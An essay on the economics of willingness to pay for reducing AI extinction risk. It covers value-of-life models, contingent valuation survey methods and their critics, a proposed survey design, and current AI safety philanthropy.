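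In Jones's model, a person can't spend more than her income, and the less she has left to consume, the more she values each dollar. An approximation that mostly ignores these effects puts the best share of GDP to spend on lowering the risk at 40% in the baseline, compared with 15.8% in the full solution.

The objection also matters less for programmes that remove only part of the risk. By the same calculation, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99% is worth $1,000, which the bus driver could pay. That reduction is still ten times as large as the one the roofer gave up for $100, but it is much closer in size than the full 1%.

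The $10 million figure comes mostly from American wages. Someone in a country with a tenth of America's income would pay far fewer dollars for the same protection, though she may want to live just as much and may be willing to give up a similar share of what she has.

### Which risk?

Experts disagree about the risk far more than about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause extinction). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A group of forecasters with strong track records put the risk at 0.38%.

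At $10 million a life, removing a risk of 0.01% is worth $1,000, removing 0.38% is worth $38,000, and removing 5% is worth $500,000, which few people could pay.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to one of the survey's questions, and that their answers varied much less than those of human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, so the similarity of their answers is poor evidence that 10% is right.

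The disagreement is not a reason to treat the risk as zero. Suppose a nurse is 80% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, but gives a 20% chance to the pessimists' estimate of 5%. Her overall estimate is 20% of 5%, or 1%, and she should pay as much as someone who is certain the risk is 1%. Jones told Gilson that nobody has to believe the probability is 90% to want to do something. But the argument fails for people who are confident that the risk is tiny. If the nurse were 99.9% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, removing the risk would be worth only $500 to her.

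### What a dollar buys

Nobody knows how much a dollar of spending lowers the risk. Engineers can measure the effect of a new guard rail by counting accidents before and after it is installed, but extinction risk can't be measured this way, so no data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. His simulations allow for almost any effect, with a year's GDP removing anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk.

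The first few billion dollars might well achieve much more than he assumes if they pay for cheap precautions that companies have neglected. They might also achieve nothing if the problem is too hard or companies ignore the results. This affects how much people should pay for a particular programme, but not how much they want the risk to fall.

When safety spending is more effective, people can be safer even though the best amount to spend is lower. When Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%. People can buy more safety with less money, so low spending would in this case be a sign that safety is cheap.

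### Does a high risk make people give up?

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. In their model, each year a selfish person faces a chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a chance M that everyone dies. Her chance of being alive in t years is (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. The higher M is, the less the future is worth to her, so she consumes more now and invests less, including in safety.

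Suppose a man has a 2% chance of dying each year, so he expects to live about 50 more years. If he then learns of a further 1% yearly risk of extinction, he expects to live only about 33 more. He now has less reason to save for retirement or to fund safety research that would take 40 years to produce benefits.

But their model holds the extinction risk constant, so the man cannot lower it. If a programme could remove the extra 1% soon, it would give him back about 17 years of life, and he would have more reason to pay for it than if the risk were smaller. Their argument applies best to slow investments and to people who think other dangers will probably kill them anyway.

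### A longer life as the prize

Some people may accept a risk of extinction because they expect AI to help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI otherwise raised economic growth to 10% a year.

How much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for higher consumption depends on how quickly they tire of consuming more. In slides from August 2025, Jones reports that people would accept a 33% risk of extinction if every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If the added satisfaction shrinks with each doubling, which he thinks is more likely for most people, they would accept 2% or less, because they would rather live longer to enjoy what they already have than consume more.

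The result changes if AI also lengthens lives. If it cured diseases such as cancer and halved death rates, even the people who care least for extra consumption would accept an extinction risk of about 25%. A selfish person cares only about her total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI. For example, if a woman expects to live 40 more years without AI and 50 if it succeeds, developing it raises her life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below 20%.

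Growiec and Prettner get answers that vary even more. Their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction for AI that raises growth to 30% a year, if every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would accept only a 0.28% risk, and at a somewhat higher level, about 1 in 87,000. They do not count the benefit of longer lives, which would make the planner more willing to take the risk.

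In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter complains that Jones ignores the true arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it. The objection is fair if the question is what humanity ought to do, but it is weaker here because a person who counts only her own life would also ignore those arguments.

People can accept a risk and still pay to reduce it. Those who drive to work accept some chance of a fatal crash, but they still buy cars with airbags. Similarly, the planner who would accept a 45% risk for the sake of growth would also give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. Someone who expects AI to give her ten extra years has more life to protect, so she loses more from each percentage point of risk. But she could die of cancer while waiting for AI to become safer, so she may support safety research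 and testing but oppose a pause.

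## How can willingness to pay for AI safety be measured?

Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment that estimates how much people would pay to reduce the risk of human extinction, from AI or any other cause. Economists have methods for valuing other things that nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare parrot, and those methods would work for AI safety up to a point. Economists could probably use them to estimate whether typical Americans would pay closer to $10 or $1,000 a year, but not to distinguish $150 from $200.

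The existing figures for what people would pay to avoid extinction seem to come from calculation alone, and none of the works described here surveyed the public. Growiec and Prettner derived theirs from assumptions about growth and risk aversion, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the official value of about $10 million per life. Houlden (2022), in *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, modelled what society should pay to avert pandemics, and found that allowing for extinction raised the total by 6% to 10% under his best-guess inputs. He calls this a numerical experiment because many of the inputs are subjective estimates. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates the benefits of halving all non-natural catastrophic risks over the next 100 years.

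Some surveys about AI come closer to measuring willingness to pay. In the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. That is a very demanding standard, but the survey attached no price to it. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people that tested support for principles for governing AI against drawbacks such as higher costs for taxpayers. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes this survey as a harder test than Fathom's two earlier ones, which found that Americans wanted guardrails. To turn support for a principle into a price, we would still need to know how much each person pays and how much safer she gets.

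Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* outlines a project on public views of extinction, including what action to prevent it would take away from work on other global problems. That is a question about priorities, so the answers would not by themselves show how much people would pay.

### A vote on a tax

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people whether they would pay a stated sum for a described public good. The version that economists trust most imitates a referendum:

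1. The survey describes a danger and a programme that would reduce it by a stated amount.
2. It explains that everyone will pay for the programme through a tax if it goes ahead.
3. It names a tax, which a computer has picked at random from a short list, and asks the respondent to vote for or against.
4. It asks why she voted that way and whether she believed the description.
5. The researchers compare the share of yes votes at each level of tax.

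Voting on a programme with a fixed tax is more familiar to people than answering the simpler question "how much would you pay?", because most have compared a proposal with its cost but few have put a price on a public good. The open question also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since someone who wants the programme and expects her tax bill to be the same whatever she answers can name an enormous sum. With a fixed tax, if she thinks her vote might count, she does best to vote yes only if the programme is worth more to her than the tax. Because the tax would be compulsory, she also can't leave others to pay.

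*Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States* (Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig, 2025) applied this method to gun violence, a danger Americans know well. Its 660 respondents voted on a package of state policies that would cut gun violence by either 20% or 40%, at a cost of $75, $200, $500 or $1,200 a year in extra tax. Those who voted yes then voted again at twice the tax, and those who voted no at half. As expected, fewer people voted yes at higher taxes. On average, a household would pay $744 a year for the 20% cut, or $97.6 billion nationwide. That is about twice a recent estimate based on the costs of shootings, which includes items such as medical bills and lost earnings but not the fear of being shot.

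Suppose we held a similar vote on an AI safety programme. A one-year tax of $20 per adult gets 80% support, $100 gets 60% and $500 gets 30%. Each respondent sees only one of these amounts, so we do not know exactly what anyone would pay. But if 80% accept $20 and 60% accept $100, about 20% of adults must have a limit somewhere between the two. To be cautious, we count each group at the bottom of its range:

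| Most they would pay | Share of adults | Counted as | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $20 | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $20 to $100 | 20% | $20 | $4 |
| $100 to $500 | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| $500 or more | 30% | $500 | $150 |

The total, $184, is a lower bound on average willingness to pay. If the programme cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the implied value of a statistical life is $184 × 10,000, or $1.84 million, less than a fifth of the official figure.

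More than four-fifths of the $184 average comes from the 30% who accepted the highest tax, $500. If a third of those people would vote yes to anything and value the programme at nothing, the average falls by at least $50. The average depends just as much on which amounts the survey offers. If the survey had also asked about $2,000 and found 10% in favour, the same method would give $334 without any change in opinion. The result of a real vote would depend far less on the top group, since a majority accepts $100 and rejects $500 in both cases.

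### Choices between programmes

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between packages instead of voting on one. A respondent might choose between programme A, which cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, delays new AI medicines by a year and costs $100, and programme B, which cuts it by 3 in 10,000, delays them by three years and costs $250, or choose neither. After a thousand or so respondents have each made about eight such choices, researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature attracts or repels people.

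Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing the effect of extra safety on a programme's score in the model by the effect of an extra dollar of tax. If each additional 1 in 10,000 cut in risk raises the score by 0.6 and each extra dollar of tax lowers it by 0.003, people would pay 0.6 ÷ 0.003 = $200 for that cut, because a $200 tax increase would exactly cancel its appeal. Unlike polls about slower AI, the same data would also show how many dollars, or how much safety, people would give up to avoid another year's delay.

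People in seven countries have already made choices of this kind about AI rules. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. Adding a tax to each package would show how much they would pay for these preferences. Choice experiments can tire respondents, though. When asked to make eight comparisons of four features, some simplify the task by considering only one feature, often the cost.

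### What people would pay to save a gecko

The closest estimates of what people would pay to prevent extinction concern other species. Pannell Discussions' *The public’s valuation of threatened species protection*, written by a co-author of the research, describes a survey that used both methods on 12 threatened Australian animals. The researchers asked what people would pay to move each species from almost certain extinction within 20 years to a low risk of extinction. They collected 2,600 responses and discarded 170.

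The median in the tax-style questions was $60 a year, with a confidence interval of $23 to $105. Amounts ranged from $7 for the Boggomoss snail to $129 for the numbat, a striped marsupial and Western Australia's state emblem. In the choice experiment, 75% of respondents would pay for a plan to prevent extinction, and the share was at least 69% even for the snail, a skink, a small fish and a rat. Respondents gain almost nothing themselves if an obscure gecko survives, so people evidently will say they would pay to keep something in existence for its own sake.

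We can't convert $60 for a gecko into a price for human survival, because the conservation plans removed nearly all of a species' risk, whereas an AI programme might reduce ours by a hundredth of a percentage point. Still, people valued a species more highly when the survey described how conservationists would protect it and let them express preferences about the methods. They may likewise offer less for AI safety if a survey proposes "a safety programme" without saying what it does than if it describes a laboratory, its inspectors and their powers.

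### What people would pay to live longer

*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026), a Melbourne Institute working paper, surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about extending their own lives. Respondents imagined a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years, and a drug that would add a stated number of years. In one version of the question, taking the drug would leave them poor for the rest of their lives. In another, their household would have to live on half its income.

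Suppose a woman has 10 years left to live, and a drug would add 10 more but leave her in poverty for all 20. She will take it if she prefers 20 years in poverty to 10 at her present standard of living. Ignoring any discount for the future, that means she thinks poverty takes away less than half of what makes a year worth living. If the drug added 40 years, she would take it unless she thought poverty took away more than four-fifths. By varying the numbers of years, Decerf and colleagues could find roughly where people switch between taking the drug and refusing it.

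Most estimates implied that a year loses at least half its value when lived in poverty, so people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life. The benchmark estimate is 1.33 years in poverty. Showing respondents photographs of how poor households live made little difference, as did age, sex, education and parenthood. Sixty-seven percent of respondents thought most people in their country would prefer 50 years free from poverty to 75 years in it.

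These answers imply an upper limit on what people would sacrifice for AI safety. Suppose a man with 40 years left faces a 10% chance that AI kills everyone tomorrow. Removing the risk raises his expected remaining life from 36 years to 40. If he cares only about his own years, he should accept lifelong poverty in return only if poverty lowers the value of each year by less than a tenth. The typical respondent put the reduction at several times that. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up at least 70% of consumption to remove the same risk, but expects AI to make up the loss many times over.

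The comparison goes beyond what the study tested, because the drug was certain to add years of life. Decerf and colleagues left out probabilities to keep the questions simple. A survey about extinction has to include them, because the only benefit it can offer people is a better chance of survival.

### Spending real money

Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, so some economists prefer experiments in which participants can lose money. Getting participants to reveal the most they would pay is hard. *PRISM-X* (2026) addressed this problem in an experiment on subscriptions to AI assistants. Participants named the most they would pay for a week's access to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold access at cost to everyone who had bid at least that much. A bid determined whether a participant bought the subscription but had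 no effect on its price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than it was worth to them.

The rule would also work for donations. Researchers would give each participant $50 and ask how much of it she would give up for them to send $50 to an AI safety laboratory. They would then draw a price between $0 and $50. If her answer is at least as high as the price, she pays the price and the laboratory gets $50. Otherwise, she keeps the full $50.

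However, such an experiment measures something different from a vote on a tax. Suppose $1 billion of research would cut everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000, and every dollar contributes equally. A $50 gift then lowers the donor's own risk by 1 in 200 billion, which is worth far less than a cent even at $10 million a life, so a purely selfish person would keep the money. But across 8 billion people the gift prevents 0.04 deaths on average, or one death per $1,250, so a generous person might give all of it. Donations therefore reflect concern for others, trust in the laboratory and the pleasure of giving, and show almost nothing about how much people would pay to protect themselves. Letting a second group give to another cause, such as flood relief, would show how much of the giving has to do with AI.

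### Pledges with a threshold

A conditional pledge lets people promise money that they will owe only if enough others promise it too. Suppose a campaign needs $400,000 for an AI testing laboratory and asks 10,000 people to pledge $50 each. If at least 8,000 agree by the deadline, the organisers charge everyone who pledged; otherwise nobody pays. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, has a fundraising page of this type for research into turning public concern about AI into action, and promises to return the money if the condition is not met.

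The threshold removes the fear of wasting $50 on a project that never starts, but people can still free ride. Someone who is confident that 8,000 others will pledge can let them pay, and her own pledge changes the outcome only if exactly 7,999 others pledge. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. This gives people who expect failure a reason to pledge, which makes failure less likely.

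The tax vote measures demand better than a campaign does, because a failed campaign could mean either that too few people wanted the project or that too many left others to fund it. A successful campaign is still good evidence that its backers want the project.

### Imaginary money

People who vote for a tax in a survey don't have to pay it, so they may overstate what they would pay. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real, and many experiments have measured it by running the same choice both ways. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 of these experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2005 and found a median factor of only 1.35, though a few studies with very large overstatements raised the mean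 to 2.6. Dividing the $184 for the invented AI programme by 1.35 gives $136, and dividing it by three gives $61.

Researchers can reduce exaggeration in these surveys in several ways. They can warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate, and ask them to vote as if they would really have to pay. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a script like this removed the bias, but later trials had mixed results. Researchers can also ask yes voters how certain they are and count only the most certain. Or they can tell respondents, truthfully, that lawmakers will see the results, so that the answers matter. When Robert Johnston compared a survey in Rhode Island with a binding vote on the same public water supply, the results matched closely.

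Few people have ever paid for anything like lower extinction risk, which is a reason to expect AI safety to be at the worse end of this range. The Rhode Island residents, by contrast, were familiar with water and knew roughly what it should cost.

### Two hundred thousand birds

Scope insensitivity may be a worse problem. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds a year were dying, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these answers are taken literally, the average person valued each bird at 4 cents in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the third.

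Exxon paid for the study while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, and the study's defenders and critics still argue about it. The survey also gave the three groups the deaths as a share of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A respondent who focused on the percentages could reasonably have thought all three losses were small.

Another explanation is psychological. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* asked people about 16 threats to health or the environment, and the average amount they offered for each threat closely followed their simple ratings of its importance. If people mainly use a dollar figure to express how much they care about a problem, the number of birds will hardly affect it. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm, so they might offer more to prevent extinction by AI than by an asteroid,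 even if the risk were the same.

The remedy is to give different groups different amounts of the good and see whether they pay more for more. Cook and colleagues' survey passed this test. Their regressions imply that people would pay roughly $500 to $600 more for a 40% cut in gun violence than for a 20% cut, so doubling the protection raised its price substantially without quite doubling it. (The comparison is loose, because the $744 comes from a different statistical model.)

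Suppose one group offers an average of $184 for the AI programme when it cuts risk by 1 in 10,000, and another group offers $230 when it cuts risk by 1 in 1,000. The survey passes a weak test, because the second group offers more for the larger cut. But the implied value of a life falls from $1.84 million to $230,000, so a researcher could get almost any value she liked by choosing the size of the cut.

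### Small numbers, protests and doubts

Part of the trouble is that 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 both sound like "hardly ever". In 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham tested whether visual aids help, using questions about car safety. Respondents who saw no visual aid offered to pay about the same for larger and smaller cuts in risk. Those who saw the risk as a few marked dots in a large field of dots offered more for the larger cut, nearly in proportion. It may also help to compare the risk to a familiar one, such as a typical American's chance of dying in a road crash this year, which is close to 1 in 10,000.

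People also differ in how large they think the risk is, so a promise to remove a tenth of it would mean a different cut to each of them. Stating the cut in absolute terms, and asking for people's own estimates after the vote, makes the answers easier to compare. But a cut of 1 in 10,000 may look trivial to someone who thinks the risk is 10%, because 9.99% would remain.

Some people vote no even though they want the programme, perhaps because they think AI companies should pay or because they object to any new tax. Economists call these protest answers. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), a survey about the Large Hadron Collider, asked respondents whether they would make a single payment of €30, then asked them to explain their choice in their own words so that the researchers could spot protests. It also offered a middle answer for unsure respondents. Cook and colleagues asked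 people who had rejected both taxes whether they would support the policies if they cost nothing.

Suppose 10% of respondents in the AI survey are protesters who vote no at every price. Leaving them out raises the average from $184 to $204. A protester may value her safety highly but would still vote against the tax in a real referendum, so the higher figure is better for estimating what safety is worth to people and the lower one is better for predicting the vote.

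Others vote no because they think the programme would fail. If respondents on average expect it to achieve half the risk reduction the survey claims, they are offering $184 for a cut of 1 in 20,000, and the implied value of a life doubles to $3.68 million. Researchers can ask people how well they expect the programme to work, but someone who has just voted no may play down its chances to justify the vote. It helps to ask yes voters the same question, and to tell different groups of respondents that different bodies, such as a federal agency or a university, would run the programme.

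### The NOAA rules and Hausman's objections

The dispute over contingent valuation grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. Many Americans who would never visit Alaska still minded the damage, and Richard Carson and colleagues estimated for the state that the median household would pay $31 to prevent another such spill, or about $2.8 billion in all. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for the rules on damages, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such figures. In 1993 the panel answered that they could be a starting point if the survey met strict conditions. Researchers should:

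- draw a random sample and interview people in person if possible;
- ask what people would pay to prevent a harm, not what they would accept as compensation for it;
- put the question as a vote on a stated cost, and let people decline to vote;
- describe the programme accurately and test the description beforehand;
- remind people that the money would leave them less for other things, and that there are alternatives to the good in question;
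- ask why they voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description;
- choose the more conservative design when in doubt.

The panel would also distrust any survey with a low response rate, or one whose answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage. Meeting all these standards is hard even for good surveys. Cook and colleagues' final completion rate was 14.6%, and nearly all their respondents answered online.

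The economist Jerry Hausman thinks no set of rules can fix contingent valuation. He and Peter Diamond argued in 1994 that a bad number is worse than none, and in 2012 he called the method "hopeless". He objects to hypothetical bias, scope insensitivity, and the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would demand to give it up, which is often far larger than economic theory predicts. He also wants surveys to pass an adding-up test, in which the amount people would pay for two goods together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first. This matters because, at the Australian survey's figure of $60 a year per species, a person would owe $720 a year for the 12 species surveyed and $6,000 for 100, which few people would pay.

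Carson and others replied that people show some of the same quirks when they buy real goods with their own money, including a gap between what they would pay for something and what they would accept to sell it. They pointed out that most scope tests find people offer to pay more for a larger benefit. They also argued that declining to put a dollar value on a benefit does not keep the question out of politics, since an agency that leaves the benefit out of its analysis in effect values it at zero.

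Hausman would rather have experts advise and elected governments decide. Experts can help estimate how much an AI safety programme would lower the risk, although they disagree widely. They have no special knowledge of how much the public values a lower risk. Hausman's criticisms seem to me strong enough to rule out deriving a precise value per life from a survey on extinction. They weaken a simpler finding less, such as that most people would accept a $100 tax and reject a $500 one.

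The gap between buying and selling prices is a further problem for AI because asking what people would pay assumes that they must buy their safety. Someone who thinks companies have no right to put her life at risk could say that the companies should pay her. She might want $10,000 to accept a risk that she would pay only $200 to avoid, or she might refuse any sum. NOAA's panel preferred asking what people would pay because it gives lower figures, and did not settle who should pay.

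### A survey for AI safety

A workable survey could ask 6,000 American adults, from a panel recruited at random, to vote on a government laboratory that would test the most powerful AI systems and have the authority to block any that failed. Respondents would read that independent scientists estimate the laboratory would lower the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years by a stated amount. Every adult would pay a one-time tax, and the laboratory would open only if a majority voted for it.

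Half of the sample would be asked about a 1 in 100,000 cut in risk and the other half about a 1 in 10,000 cut, with both shown as dots. At the official value of life, the smaller cut is worth $100 and the larger one $1,000, so the taxes should range from well below $100 to well above $1,000, for example $10, $50, $200, $1,000 and $3,000. If people understand the risks and their incomes don't limit them much, the average offer should be nearly ten times higher for the larger cut. An increase from $60 to $450 would be encouraging, but one from $60 to $75 would suggest that most people were expressing an opinion about AI. Before they see the data, the researchers should commit to reporting the votes in that second case and not calculating a value of life.

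To separate self-interest from concern for others, the survey could divide each half into three groups:

- The first decides whether to pay for protection against a fault in AI-controlled equipment that could kill only the respondent.
- The second votes on the laboratory, which protects everyone alive, including her.
- The third votes on a fund against an AI danger that cannot arise until 2150, when she will be dead.

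With two cuts, three groups and five taxes, each combination would have 200 people. Suppose the three groups offer an average of $80, $200 and $50 for the same cut. About $80 of the $200 would then reflect self-interest and the other $120 concern for people alive now, while the $50 would be what people would pay for the longtermist part of the case. Parents' answers could show how much of the $120 is for their own children.

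The subtraction is only approximate. Magnus Johannesson and colleagues found in Sweden in 1996 that people would pay less for a public road safety programme than for a private device that cut their own risk by the same amount, although the programme also protected others. Some may have disliked the tax that would fund the programme, and a considerate voter may also mind imposing it on neighbours who don't want it. The survey should therefore collect the payment through the respondent's tax bill in all three groups.

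Self-interest and concern for others can also work together. A fundraising campaign in Alaska used different messages in different areas. A message about benefits to the donor made people about 6.6% more likely to give and raised contributions by 23%. A message about benefits to others also made people more likely to give, but had no clear effect on the average gift.

After the vote, respondents would say how certain they were, why they voted as they did, how well they expected the laboratory to work and how likely they thought extinction was. They would also say whether they had heard of effective altruism or longtermism, so that the researchers could report separately the offers of people who had not. Finally, everyone would decide how much of a $20 bonus to give to AI safety research. Half would know that the choice was real, and half would be asked to imagine it. If the imagined gifts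 averaged $9 and the real ones $6, people would be exaggerating by half. That ratio may not hold for taxes, but it would be a better guide than an average over studies of other goods, because it would come from the same people and concern the same cause.

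## What do people already pay and do for AI safety?

Donors outside governments and the AI companies gave roughly $570 million for AI safety in 2025, and at least 70% of it came from funders that grew out of effective altruism. The general public gave very little, but giving would look much the same even if nearly everyone wanted a lower extinction risk, because a donation of any size barely improves the donor's own safety.

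### Who gives the money

The most detailed count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists what the larger funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
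| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1M | $4M |
| Four newer funders | little or no figure | $166M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

The 2025 figures total about $566 million. The 2026 figures total $1.6 billion, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that is hardly independent of the AI companies because its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

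These totals are rough. Manifund built them from public grant lists, job advertisements and private conversations, and warns that some money is counted twice, for example when one fund passes a grant through another. The largest figure, $409 million, is also the least certain. It combines $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety research, security and building the field. Using that figure instead lowers the 2025 total to about $508 million.

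The table also has smaller errors in both directions. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants went to AI, so about $5 million of its $35 million shouldn't count as AI safety funding. The table also leaves out $7 million in grants from the Future of Life Institute. Manifund's larger database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety grants going back to 2007, but it isn't much more reliable. AI sorts most of the grants by cause, and Manifund (2026) uses its own best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

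Giving is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

Effective altruists provided between 72% and 96% of the 2025 total, depending on whom we count. The lower figure includes only Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving still gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's early figures, and the Long-Term Future Fund began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The higher figure adds Longview, Macroscopic, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These four belong to the same network, although not all of their donors would call themselves effective altruists.

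In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace this concentration to the field's origins. The field began with modest gifts from a small group of private donors and kept close ties to a few major ones as it grew. People worried about AI presented it mainly as a technical problem, while campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems that concerned everyone. Campos and Schiff compare the AI field to other elite-led movements, such as the one for nuclear safety.

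### Other foundations

Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the only clearly mainstream foundation in the table, and it gave less than 2% of the 2025 total. The Packard Foundation, a large California charity, has made two grants worth $450,000 for meetings where scientists from different countries discuss AI's risks (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

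Mainstream foundations spend much more on other harms from AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a five-year programme by ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and its examples of security are driverless cars and automated loan decisions. The announcement does not mention extinction. The first grants came to just over $18 million, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

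If AI safety means protection from any harm, this programme counts, and its average of $100 million a year would raise the mainstream foundations' share from under 2% to about 17%. The foundations' priorities are also closer to those of the public, which tends to put jobs and children ahead of extinction.

Few large donors have started funding AI safety because of the recent publicity. The July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. That may be changing. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, had raised over $60 million in 2026 by August. In September the German investor Jan Beckers, who had supported AI safety work since 2023, pledged €50 million over three to seven years. But pledges don't always become grants. The Navigation Fund,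 cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived.

### Small donors

The best count of small donors comes from Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepts gifts from anyone. It received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That is an average of about $690 each, which a few large gifts may have raised. The fund also covers dangers other than AI, and Longview is now closing it.

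Anyone can also give through Manifund's website, which handled about $5.9 million in 2025. At least $1.75 million of that came from another fund in the table. If small donors gave all the rest, plus everything the Long-Term Future Fund paid out, that money and the Longview gifts would add up to about $7 million, or just over 1% of the 2025 total.

The true figure could be several times higher, because none of these counts include a $50 gift sent straight to a research group or a campaign, but it would still be small. In September 2026, 37% of American adults, or about 98 million people, saw a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity or thought it almost certain. Longview's fund had one donor for every 45,000 of them. Even if a hundred times as many people gave in other ways, there would be only about one donor for every 450.

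### Signatures, protests and deleted apps

People can also act on AI without giving money. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Over 100,000 signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement gives extinction as one of several reasons, including lost jobs and freedoms, so we can't tell how many people signed because of the risk of extinction.

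Signing is free and takes a minute, so free riding is a poor explanation for why millions more didn't sign. More likely, most people who would have agreed never saw the statement.

Very few people have protested to prevent extinction from AI, even though attending a protest takes only an afternoon. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 to demand a halt to the AI race, Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The organisers wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did the same. One political organiser told Transformer that extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and expected concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to attract them instead.

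Customers have also switched AI products over ethics. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government cut ties with the company, and OpenAI quickly signed an agreement with the Pentagon. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, and Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The people who deleted ChatGPT may still have been a small fraction of its users. The dispute also wasn't about extinction, and someone who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone gains little by switching between companies that are both building it.

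Still, these customers cancelled their accounts even though no single cancellation could change Pentagon policy. People don't always free ride, and they can act on an AI issue within a day if it is in the news and the action is obvious.

### An army funded by gifts

Low giving does not prove low demand. Americans want national defence, but they pay for it through taxes and borrowing. The United States spends around $900 billion a year on it, or about $3,400 per adult. Anyone who wants to contribute more can do so, since the Treasury has accepted gifts to the government since 1843. But even its separate appeal for gifts to reduce the public debt brings in only a few million dollars in a typical year.

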